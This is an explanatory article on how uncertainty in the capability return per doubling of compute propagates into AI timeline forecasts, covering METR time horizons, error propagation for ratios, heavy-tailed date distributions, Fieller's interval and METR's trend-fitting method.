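# How uncertainty about capability gained per doubling of compute carries into AI timeline forecasts

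## The calculation that turns compute growth into a date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as completing a software task that would take a skilled engineer a month. Some forecasters survey experts, some extend the trend in test scores, and others reason from the inputs to AI systems, especially compute, the amount of calculation developers use to build a model. Compute has grown fast and fairly steadily for years, and companies' spending plans give some idea of how it will grow next.

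To turn compute growth into a date, a forecaster needs to know how much more capable AI systems become each time compute doubles. The forecaster then divides by this rate, which researchers have measured only roughly.

### The formula

Suppose that ability must still double N times before it reaches the forecaster's threshold. Compute doubles once every D years, and each doubling of compute doubles ability r times. After T years compute has doubled T/D times, so ability has doubled r × T/D times. Setting that equal to N and solving for T gives

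$$T = \frac{N \times D}{r}$$

N is the number of capability doublings remaining, and D is the compute doubling time. The divisor r is the return per compute doubling, or the return for short, which economists would call an elasticity. With a return of 1, capability doubles each time compute does, and with a return of 0.5, it doubles once for every two doublings of compute. D/r is therefore the capability doubling time, and forecasters disagree mostly about this number.

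### What doubles: the time horizon

Most test scores are capped at 100%, so a system that scores 60% cannot double its score. Many forecasters therefore use the time horizon, a scale from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent (a model plus the software that gives it tools) six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

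The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work by itself. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a human does. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has even odds on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also better defined than most paid work, because METR needs instructions that a newcomer can follow and results that a program can check.

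A common threshold is a horizon of one month, which METR counts as 167 working hours.

The formula treats every doubling as an equal step, but there is some evidence that they are not equal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Task difficulty for AI systems barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The strongest models are well past the easy range, so the estimated number of doublings still ahead is fairly reliable. However, the speed estimated from past progress may be too high, because some of those doublings were easier.

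### Three quantities called compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Research compute, which some papers call experimental compute, is used for trial runs of new methods. Research compute can be much larger than training compute. In one of its checks, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts training at a tenth of OpenAI's total.

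Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a better method reaches the same result with half the operations, efficiency doubles, and so does effective compute, even without more chips.

### Two returns and the growth rates that go with them

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Write Y for the horizon, C for training compute and A for the efficiency of the methods. Then

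$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = r_{\text{fixed}}\left(\frac{d\log C}{dt} + \frac{d\log A}{dt}\right)$$

The growth rate of the horizon is the fixed-algorithm return multiplied by the sum of the growth rates for training compute and algorithms. The fixed-algorithm return is the number of times the horizon doubles when training compute doubles and the methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.454, using families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. At that value, doubling compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

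But methods do not stay the same, and part of the reason is that developers spend more compute on research. Whitfill and colleagues take a standard model of research from economics, in which progress depends on the resources that go in and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a transition of some months, the efficiency of algorithms in this model grows at a constant multiple of the growth rate of research compute. For OpenAI they use a multiple of about 0.95, from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill. If research and training compute grow in step, the total return follows:

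$$r_{\text{total}} = 0.454 \times (1 + 0.95) \approx 0.89$$

So each doubling of physical compute almost doubles the horizon, since it makes possible both a bigger model and better methods. Whitfill and colleagues observe a similar pattern at OpenAI, whose compute and model horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which amounts to a total return of about 1.

To count algorithmic progress exactly once, a forecast has to pair the fixed-algorithm return, which excludes it, with the growth of effective compute, which includes it. The total return already includes algorithmic progress, so a forecast based on it has to use the growth of physical compute alone.

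### A worked example

If training compute grows 5× a year, it doubles every 5.2 months. If algorithms also become 3.5 times as efficient each year, the two gains multiply, so effective compute grows 17.5× a year and doubles every 2.9 months. If the time horizon doubles 0.454 times for each doubling of effective compute, it doubles about every 6.4 months (2.9 ÷ 0.454).

Dividing 5.2 months by the total return of 0.89 gives 5.8 months, nearly the same answer as before. The two differ slightly because a multiple of 0.95 implies that algorithms gain about 4.6× a year, somewhat more than 3.5×.

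Pairing a return with the wrong measure of compute can badly distort the forecast. Applying the fixed-algorithm return to physical compute gives a doubling every 11.4 months, because it leaves out algorithmic progress. Applying the total return to effective compute gives a doubling every 3.3 months, because it counts that progress twice. The two results differ by a factor of more than three even when every measurement is correct.

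Even the two correct pairings part company when compute slows down. Suppose that compute comes to double every 10.3 months instead of every 5.2. A forecaster who uses the fixed-algorithm return and leaves algorithms at 3.5× a year gets a horizon that doubles every 8.9 months. With the total return the doubling time simply doubles, to 11.7 months, because less compute for research also means slower progress in methods. (These are own calculations from the published inputs, as are the other conversions into months and doublings below.)

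The 6.4 months falls within the 6 to 7 months that METR gives for the long-run trend in measured horizons, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Whitfill and colleagues got the 3.5× by running the same equation backwards, dividing the observed growth of the horizon by the return and then subtracting the growth of compute. Putting the result back into the equation therefore gives roughly the trend they started from, whatever the return is. The inferred gain in algorithms would have been about 15× a year if they had measured a return of 0.3, and 1.7× with a return of 0.6, but the horizon would still have doubled every 6.4 months in either case. The agreement has some independent support, since 3.5× is close to what Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 by another method.

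### How current the inputs are

The 5× figure for compute growth is the top of a range. Whitfill and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Sevilla and Roldán, of the research organisation Epoch AI, that the training compute of leading models grows 4–5× a year. At 4×, the example gives 6.9 months instead of 6.4, so this input is not the main source of uncertainty.

The figure for algorithms now looks less reliable. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that the company's scores on a general index of ability had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping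 with the research.

If the time horizon grew faster by the same factor, it would double about every 3.4 months. With compute growth and the return unchanged, algorithmic efficiency would then have to grow around 46× a year, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the return has not stayed at 0.454, or perhaps the index no longer tracks the time horizon. One company's results are also weak evidence about the whole industry. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

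Whatever the right split, the result complicates the total return, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. If AI labour is now also a large input, a single multiple of compute growth no longer captures how fast methods improve.

### Doublings remaining as leverage

An error in the capability doubling time accumulates with each doubling. If the true figure is 7.4 months and the forecaster uses 6.4, the forecast date will be too early by one month for every doubling remaining.

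Going from a one-hour horizon to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At 6.4 months each, that is 3.9 years, and a one-month error in the doubling time moves the date by more than seven months. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours takes only 3.4 doublings, or 1.8 years, and the same error moves the date by a little over three months. A forecast can therefore become more precise as models cover part of the distance, even if no one has measured the return to compute any better.

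An error in the starting point, by contrast, shifts the date by the same amount whether the threshold is near or far. Misjudging the current horizon by a factor of two adds or removes one doubling, which is 6.4 months here. METR puts the usual error bars at about a factor of two each way, and wider for recent models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A horizon of one month of work is 6.5 doublings from the low end of that interval and 3.0 from the high end, a difference of almost two years.

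*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, can be used to compare errors in the doubling time with errors in the horizons themselves. Changing how the analysis handles human completion times always changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which shifts the forecast date by under five months when starting from a one-hour horizon. A systematic error in those human times, as large as the spread between individual people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, which shifts the date by nearly eight months from any starting horizon. The comparison covers only errors in timing the humans, not whether the trend will continue.

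The starting point for the count in late 2026 is in dispute. The last model METR added to its public tracker before the autumn was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May, and METR warned then that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. METR has since widened the set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November, and the additions include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

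Naam collects figures that lie much further apart. At the high end, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. At the low end, in internal data on the tasks that Google and OpenAI researchers give to AI systems, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

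| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Years at 6.4 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 35 hours (middle of Todd's estimate) | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 16 hours (limit of METR's earlier tasks, 50% success) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 80% success) | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 16 minutes (research tasks at OpenAI, 80% success) | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| 9 minutes (research tasks at Google, 80% success) | 10.1 | 5.4 |

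The rows do not all use the same target, since a month-long horizon is harder to reach at 80% success than at 50%. The last two rows are probably also too optimistic. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. If so, 6.4 months is too short a doubling time for real research tasks, and the error would add up over nine or ten doublings.

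## How error in the return widens and skews the projected date

The 6.4 months used to calculate those years is the estimated doubling time of effective compute divided by the estimated return, so errors in both estimates affect the projected date.

How badly they do so depends mostly on how large the return is compared with its own standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. A return of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.1 gives a usable range of dates. A return of 0.2 with the same standard error gives a range whose late end is fifty times the central date. (Worked numbers without a named source are own calculations.)

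### Adding up errors in logarithms

The formula is easier to handle with a growth rate than with a doubling time. Let g be the number of times compute doubles in a year, so that g = 1/D. The date is then T = N/(g × r), and taking natural logarithms turns the division into subtraction:

$$\ln T = \ln N - \ln g - \ln r$$

Treat N as exact for now. If the forecaster's value of ln g is too high by a, and the value of ln r is too high by b, then ln T comes out too low by a + b. The squared error is a² + b² + 2ab. Now average this over all the errors the forecaster might have made. The average of a² is the variance of ln g, the average of b² is the variance of ln r, and the average of ab is their covariance, which is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign. So

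$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln T) = \operatorname{Var}(\ln g) + \operatorname{Var}(\ln r) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\ln g, \ln r)$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The standard deviation of a logarithm, or log error for short, can be read almost as a percentage error. With a log error of 0.2, the true value is within a factor of 1.22 of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

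Suppose the log error is 0.2 for compute growth and 0.3 for the return. If the two errors are independent, their covariance is zero and the variance of ln T is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, which gives a log error of 0.36. If ln T is normally distributed, its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.71, on either side of the middle. Since e^0.71 is about 2.0, the time to the projected date could be off by a factor of two, and the interval for a four-year forecast runs from 2.0 to 8.1 years.

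The errors are squared before they are added, so the larger one accounts for most of the total. Eliminating the error in compute growth would narrow the factor only from 2.0 to 1.8, while halving the error in the return would narrow it to 1.6.

Error in the number of doublings remaining adds variance in the same way. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies that 3.0 to 6.5 doublings remained before a month-long horizon, a log error of about 0.2. Including this error raises the factor to 2.2.

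### When the two errors are related

The covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both log errors, here 0.2 × 0.3. A correlation of 0.5 either way changes the answer noticeably:

| Correlation between the errors in compute growth and in the return | Log error of the date | 95% range, as a factor either way | Range for a four-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.26 | 1.7 | 2.4 to 6.7 years |
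| 0 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 2.0 to 8.1 years |
| +0.5 | 0.44 | 2.35 | 1.7 to 9.4 years |

The sign of the correlation is easy to get wrong. Textbook formulas for the error of a ratio, such as the one in Franz's *Ratios* (2007), subtract twice the covariance between the numerator and the denominator. Here the numerator is the compute doubling time and the denominator is the return. A longer doubling time means slower growth, so a correlation of +0.5 between the return and compute growth is a correlation of −0.5 between the return and the doubling time. A forecaster who puts the growth correlation into the textbook formula will get a factor of 1.7 instead of the correct 2.35.

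The correlation often arises because the forecaster estimates compute growth and the return from the same data. Suppose the horizon doubled twice last year and compute doubled four times, so the true return is 0.5. A forecaster who wrongly counts five compute doublings will estimate the return at 0.4. Multiplying five by 0.4 still gives two horizon doublings a year, so the two errors cancel and the projected date is right.

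The errors cancel only while the forecaster keeps using the same wrong figure for compute growth. If the forecaster instead takes future growth from companies' spending plans, and these correctly imply four doublings a year, multiplying four by 0.4 gives 1.6 doublings of the horizon a year instead of two. The projected wait is then 25% too long.

The return and the growth rate of compute can also be correlated for reasons other than measurement error. Investors may fund more compute when earlier compute has brought large gains, so that high returns and fast growth occur together. But compute may also grow faster than researchers can learn to use it, which would lower the return in the years when growth is highest. It is hard to say which effect is larger, since there are only a few years and a few companies to compare.

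A simulation that draws the two inputs independently leaves out both kinds of correlation. Its range of dates will be too wide if the estimates came from shared data, as in the example, and too narrow if high returns and fast growth go together in reality.

### Why the late end stretches further than the early end

A factor of two either way is already lopsided in years, since 8.1 is four years later than the central date and 2.0 is only two years earlier. That calculation assumed that the return is as likely to be twice the estimate as half of it. A regression normally reports an estimate plus or minus a standard error, which implies instead that errors of equal size in either direction are equally likely. With 0.45 plus or minus 0.1, a true return of 0.25 is as likely as one of 0.65. This skews the date later, because raising the return by half shortens the wait by a third, while cutting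 the return by half doubles it.

Write e for the relative error, the standard error divided by the estimate. If the return follows a normal distribution and everything else is exact, the 95% limits of the date, as multiples of the central date, are

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1.96\,e} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1 - 1.96\,e}$$

| Relative error of the return | Early end | Late end | Range for a four-year forecast |
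|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 3.3 to 5.0 years |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.64 | 2.9 to 6.6 years |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 2.7 to 7.8 years |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 2.4 | 2.5 to 9.7 years |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 4.6 | 2.2 to 18.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 50 | 2.0 to 200 years |
| above 0.51 | about 0.5 | none | about 2 years to never |

Raising the relative error in the return from 0.25 to 0.5 moves the early end of a four-year forecast eight months earlier and the late end 192 years later. At a relative error of about 0.51 (1/1.96), the lower limit of the return reaches zero, where extra compute adds no capability and the forecast has no late end.

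Simulations can hide this. At a relative error of 0.5, about 2.3% of the draws from a normal distribution are negative, and dividing by them produces dates in the past. A draw with a zero or negative return means that compute alone never gets the system to the threshold, so it belongs at the late end of the range. Counting it there gives the table's 95% range of 0.51 to 50 times the central date. A program that simply sorts its results puts the negative draws at the early end and gives 0.41 to 6.0. Discarding them gives 0.50 to 6.1, which looks more sensible but still understates the late end.

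Statisticians have proposed several cut-offs for how small the relative error must be before a forecaster can ignore the skew and quote the date plus or minus a single margin. These cut-offs apply to slightly different problems. Franz simulated the Taylor method (also called the delta method), which treats the ratio as a straight line near the estimate and puts equal margins on both sides. He recommends it only if the relative error of the denominator is below a third. *A Note on the Ratio of Two Normally Distributed Variables* puts the limit at 0.39, but for a transformed version of the ratio. Díaz-Francés and Rubio (2013), in *On the existence of a normal approximation to the distribution*, proved that a normal curve can fit the ratio around its centre if both relative errors meet certain conditions. An unsigned tutorial, *The distribution of the ratio of two independent normals*, gives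 their condition on the denominator as a relative error below 0.1, which corresponds to the first row of the table, where the range is nearly symmetric.

*Ratios of Normal Variables* (Marsaglia, 2006) gives a rule for when a ratio is roughly normal. The denominator must lie more than four standard errors from zero, which is a relative error below 0.25, and the numerator must lie within about 2.26 standard errors of zero, after an adjustment for correlation. Timeline forecasts usually fail the second condition because forecasters know the compute doubling time, which is the numerator, much better than the return. With a relative error of 0.1, the doubling time is ten standard errors from zero. The rule therefore doesn't cover these forecasts, and the skew in the 0.25 row is real.

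The skew also makes plus-or-minus ranges miss on one side. When the return has a relative error of 0.25 and everything else is exact, the Taylor method's 95% range misses the true date about 7.5% of the time, and in every miss the true date is later than the end of the range.

### Why small returns are the danger

One might hope that a smaller return would come with a smaller error, which would keep the relative error constant. Usually it doesn't. If researchers estimate the return as the slope of a line through n models, with the logarithm of compute on one axis and the logarithm of the horizon on the other, the standard error of the slope is

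$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{scatter of the models around the line}}{\text{spread of the models in compute} \times \sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error of the slope does not depend on the slope itself, so with a scatter of one horizon doubling, a spread of three compute doublings and eleven models, it is about 0.1 whether the line is steep or almost flat. The scatter may well shrink somewhat if the return is low, but the part that comes from noisy benchmarks will not. Halving the error takes four times as many models, or models that differ twice as much in compute.

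The next comparison is between returns of 0.45 and 0.2, both with a standard error of 0.1 and with effective compute doubling every 2.9 months.

| | Return of 0.45 | Return of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 95% range of the return | 0.254 to 0.646 | 0.004 to 0.396 |
| Central capability doubling time | 6.4 months | 14.5 months |
| 95% range of the doubling time | 4.5 to 11.4 months | 7.3 to 725 months |

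The 725 months is about sixty years for a single doubling. The lower return makes the central forecast 2.25 times as long and widens the range from one a planner could use to one nobody could. Near 0.2, the date is about five times as sensitive to a small error in the return as it is near 0.45, because the slope of 1/r is proportional to 1/r².

Switching to the total return does not by itself reduce the relative error. The forecaster gets the total return by multiplying the fixed-algorithm return by 1.95, which moves it further from zero. If that multiplier were exact, the standard error would grow by the same factor and the relative error would stay the same. But the multiplier has its own error, which increases the relative error.

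Errors in the compute figures bias the estimated return downward. Measurement error in a regression's horizontal variable makes the fitted line too flat, an effect Franz discusses as attenuation. The estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the ratio of the variable's true variance to its observed variance. If models' true compute has a standard deviation of two doublings, and the errors in outsiders' estimates have a standard deviation of one doubling, the slope shrinks to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of its true value. A true return of 0.45 would then look like 0.36, and the projected wait would be 25% too long. Franz adds that correlated measurement errors can push the slope the other way, so the direction of the bias is not certain.

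### The tail of very late dates

The forecast has a tail of dates later than the 95% range, and the shape of that tail depends on what the forecaster believes about returns very close to zero.

A probability density is the amount of probability per unit of some quantity, so a narrow strip of returns has a probability of roughly its width times the density there. The date is later than x exactly when the return is positive but smaller than N × D/x. That is a narrow strip next to zero. If the density at zero has some positive value f(0), then for large x

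$$P(T > x) \approx f(0) \times \frac{N \times D}{x}$$

Doubling x halves the strip, and so only halves the chance. By comparison, for a normal distribution, the chance of being more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 700 times smaller than the chance of being more than two above it.

The average date is then infinite. Dates between x and 2x come from returns in a range of width N × D/(2x), so their probability is about f(0) × N × D/(2x). Each of those dates is at least x, so together they add at least f(0) × N × D/2 to the average. This amount doesn't depend on x, so the stretch from 100 to 200 years adds as much as the stretch from 200 to 400, and so does each stretch after it, without end. If the return can also be negative, there is a matching tail of negative dates, and the average is undefined.

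Lehmann and Shaffer (1988), in *Inverted Distributions*, showed that very weak assumptions about a quantity are enough to give its reciprocal "Cauchy tails". Dividing one normal quantity by another gives a Cauchy distribution when both have a mean of zero. Franz notes that the average of many draws from this distribution is no more informative than a single draw.

Whether an infinite average matters depends on f(0), which depends very strongly on the relative error. For a normally distributed return and a central date four years away, a relative error of 0.4 gives about a 1 in 2,200 chance of a date more than 400 years away, on top of a 0.6% chance of never. At 0.25 the chance of such a distant date is about 1 in 170,000, and at 0.1 it is negligible. Marsaglia therefore argues that in many applications one can assume the denominator never falls more than four standard errors below its mean,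 which makes every average finite. Real data can also look close to normal even when the theoretical distribution has no mean. *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024) gives the example of a measure of how much students learn from a course, where a normal curve typically fits the observed ratios closely.

A correlation between the inputs cannot remove the tail, unless it is perfect. Marsaglia shows that any ratio of two normal quantities, correlated or not, can be shifted and rescaled into (a + x)/(b + y), where x and y are independent normal quantities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number b is the denominator's mean divided by its standard deviation, and the correlation does not enter into it. For a timeline forecast b is just 1 divided by the relative error of the return. Errors that cancel will shrink the whole distribution,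 but its far end still falls as 1/x. (David Hinkley had objected in 1969 that this reduction must be wrong, because it turns five parameters into four. Marsaglia's answer is that tripling both halves of a ratio leaves the ratio unchanged, and he notes that Hinkley later published a correction.)

### Why medians and quantiles are safer than means

Simulations make the problem easy to miss because a computer always returns a finite average. Daly, Hess and Train demonstrated this in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models* (2012), running each simulation ten times with ten million draws per run. Their example came from transport economics, where researchers estimate what travellers would pay to save time by dividing a coefficient for travel time by a coefficient for cost.

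When Daly and colleagues spread the cost coefficient evenly between 0 and −1, the true average was infinite, but the ten simulated averages were finite, with a mean of 60.2 and a standard deviation of 13.9. With a normal cost coefficient and a relative error of 0.6, the simulated averages had a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 6.57, although no true average exists. Only a triangular distribution, whose density falls to zero at zero, gave averages that agreed to within about 0.01, and even then the simulated variance was finite while the true variance was infinite. Daly and colleagues point out that most analysts run a simulation only once, in which case the output shows no sign of the problem.

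The median date has none of these problems. It equals N × D divided by the median return, whatever the shape of the tail. Other percentiles of the date can be calculated from the corresponding percentiles of the return in the same way, as long as the forecaster counts zero and negative returns as "never". If 4% of the draws have no date, the 97.5th percentile is "never", and the forecaster can say so and give the 90th instead. For simulations that stop at a fixed year, the useful number to report is the share of runs that have not reached the threshold by then.

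A similar problem arises when a capability doubling time is worked out for each group of models and the results are averaged. Franz calls this the index method and found that it can fail badly, because any group whose measured return happens to land near zero contributes an enormous doubling time. For data with the usual amounts of noise, larger samples made its confidence levels worse, because the average converged more tightly on a biased value. It is better to average the returns first and divide afterwards.

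Franz warns about another shortcut, the zero-variance method, which treats the denominator as exact and gives the ratio only the numerator's error. A forecaster does this by entering a fixed value for the return and letting only compute growth vary. With log errors of 0.2 for compute growth and 0.3 for the return, the range would be a factor of 1.5 either way instead of 2.0.

### Choosing a distribution for the return

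The far tail of the projected date depends on the probability density of the return near zero, so when the relative error is large, the shape of the distribution matters as much as the standard error. Daly and colleagues give a theorem that classifies the common distributions. If the density has a positive limit at zero, the reciprocal of the return has no finite average. If the density falls to zero fast enough as the return approaches zero, the average is finite, and a faster fall also makes the variance and higher moments finite. If returns below some positive number have zero probability, all of these moments are finite.

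If the return follows a log-normal distribution (its logarithm is normal), the average date is always finite, because the density falls to zero faster than any power of the return as the return approaches zero. If the return follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, whether the average is finite depends on the curve's shape parameter. A normal distribution does not give a finite average, even when cut off at zero, because its density does not fall to zero as the return approaches zero.

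The next table shows one estimate under four distributions, each with the same mean return and the same relative error of 0.5. Dates are given as multiples of the central date.

| Distribution of the return | Median date | 95% range | Average date | Chance of a date beyond ten times the central one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 1.12 | 0.44 to 2.8 | 1.25 | 2 in a million |
| Gamma | 1.09 | 0.46 to 3.7 | 1.33 | 0.08% |
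| Uniform, from 0.13 to 1.87 times the mean return | 1.00 | 0.55 to 5.6 | 1.52 | none |
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.51 to 50 | does not exist | 3.6%, including 2.3% "never" |

The medians differ by 12% at most, while the late ends differ by a factor of 18. At a relative error of 0.2, the late ends for the same four choices range from about 1.5 to 1.65, so a forecaster could pick any of them without much harm.

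Researchers can rarely tell from measurements alone which row is right. The return in a forecast is a single unknown number, so there is no set of returns to compare with the four curves. Researchers could measure it separately in many groups of models, but the curves differ mainly at very low returns, where few measurements would fall. If the normal distribution were correct and researchers had twenty exact measurements, there would be a 48% chance that none fell below a tenth of the mean, the region on which the late dates depend. Real measurements would also be noisier.

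Forecasters then have to choose a distribution by judging which returns are plausible. More training compute with the same methods seldom makes a model worse, so the normal distribution, which allows negative returns, is a poor fit. But a return close to zero is quite conceivable, for instance if developers run out of good training data. The log-normal distribution gives almost no probability to such returns, and forecasters often choose it only because it keeps the return positive. Forecasters who think near-zero returns are plausible could use a gamma distribution, or assign a separate probability to compute no longer helping and use a log-normal for the rest. The second option lets readers see that probability and disagree with it.

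### Fieller's interval

Forecasters who would rather not choose a distribution for the true return can ask only which capability doubling times are compatible with the measurements. The British statistician Edgar Fieller developed the method for answering this kind of question between the 1930s and the 1950s.

Let d be a candidate for the doubling time D/r. If d is the true value, then D − d × r is exactly zero, and the measured version of that difference should be close to zero too. How close depends on its standard error, which follows from the ordinary rule for the variance of a difference. Fieller keeps every d for which

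$$\left|\hat D - d\,\hat r\right| \le 1.96\,\sqrt{\sigma_D^2 - 2d\,\sigma_{Dr} + d^2\sigma_r^2}$$

Here the hats mark the estimates, the two σ² terms with single subscripts are the squared standard errors, and the middle term contains the covariance of the two estimates. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in d, in which the coefficient of d² is r̂² − 1.96²σ_r². This coefficient is positive exactly when the estimated return is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and the compatible values of d then form a finite interval between the two roots.

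With a compute doubling time of 2.9 months (standard error 0.29), a return of 0.45 (standard error 0.1), and no covariance, the central estimate of the capability doubling time is 6.4 months. Fieller's interval is 4.2 to 11.7 months. The Taylor method gives 3.4 to 9.5 months, which is too low at both ends. If the compute doubling time is known exactly, Fieller's limits reduce to the simple formula behind the table of relative errors.

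If the return is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.1, the interval runs from 7.0 to 725 months. If the standard error rises to 0.105, the return is no longer significant, the coefficient of d² turns negative, and the compatible values lie outside the roots. They now include everything above 6.9 months and everything below about −500 months, which would mean that ability slowly declines as compute grows. The measurements still rule out very fast progress but no longer set a latest date.

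von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture of why this happens. Plot the estimate as a point, with the return on the horizontal axis and the compute doubling time on the vertical one. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Draw an ellipse around the point to show the uncertainty, then the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse, and the slopes between them are the interval. As the ellipse moves left toward a return of zero, the upper line gets steeper. When the ellipse touches the vertical axis the upper line is vertical, and the slope has no upper limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, any slope at all is possible, but that would need a compute doubling time indistinguishable from zero, which is not a worry here.

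When Franz recalculated the interval for one ratio from a 2002 study, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, and every other method he applied gave one below 10. The denominator was only just significant, and slightly more noise would have left Fieller's interval with no upper limit. In all his simulations, Fieller's intervals contained the true ratio close to 95% of the time, even where the other methods broke down. Kordas and Petrakos (2017), in *The Distribution of the Ratio of Normal Random Variables*, reached the same conclusions from Fieller's interval and from the exact distribution of the ratio, using historical measurements of the Earth's flattening.

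### Why no method can always give a latest date

An interval with no upper end can be unavoidable. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that in a broad class of problems no method can always give a finite confidence interval. The class includes most regressions with measurement error in the horizontal variable, as well as reading a regression line backwards to find where it reaches a given height. A timeline forecast involves much the same problem, since it estimates when a trend will reach a threshold.

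If the true return were 0.001 in one world and 0.0001 in another, researchers measuring it with a standard error of 0.1 would collect practically identical data in both, and any method would give them practically identical intervals. But the true time to the projected date would be ten times longer in the second world, and a still smaller return would make it longer again. A method that always gives a finite interval will therefore miss the true date almost every time in some of these worlds, whatever its nominal confidence level. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, point out that a larger sample does not solve this problem if researchers fix its size in advance.

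Researchers have tried some ways around this, without success. One is to use Fieller's method but publish only the finite intervals. Tsao (1998) found that under some conditions this reduces the guaranteed coverage to zero. Another is the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and looks at the spread of the results. Franz explains that the same theorem applies to ordinary bootstrap intervals because they are always finite, but it does not apply to a special version that resamples Fieller's statistic instead of the ratio. Dufour (1994) reached a similar conclusion for a related problem in econometrics, where neither the bootstrap nor more refined approximations could fix intervals built from standard errors.

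The theorem stops applying if the forecaster can rule out very small returns. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) proves that, with a positive lower bound for the denominator, valid intervals of finite length exist up to a certain confidence level. In a timeline forecast, the bound has to come from outside the measurement, perhaps from an argument about how scaling has behaved over many years, and it sets the latest possible date. With a central return of 0.45, a bound of 0.2 limits the time to the projected date to 2.25 times the central estimate, and a bound of 0.1 limits it to 4.5 times. Daly and colleagues recommend bounds of this kind, though they admit that choosing one in advance might look arbitrary.

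## METR's time-horizon trend: a forecast that does not separate out compute

A forecaster can also skip the return entirely. METR plots the time horizon of each leading model against its release date, draws a straight line through the points and extends the line to the threshold. If the slope is s horizon doublings a year, then

$$T = \frac{N}{s}$$

In the earlier notation, s = g × r, where r is the total return. METR estimates the product without estimating either factor. The date still comes from dividing by an uncertain number, but researchers know this number much better than they know r. (Dates and other conversions without a named source are again own calculations.)

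### How METR fits the line and its error bars

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has two steps. The first fits the S-shaped curve described earlier to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes humans a time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Each task in a family of similar tasks gets a weight of one over the square root of the family's size, so a family of sixteen counts four times as much as a task with no similar ones. The second step is an ordinary regression of the logarithm of h on the model's release date.

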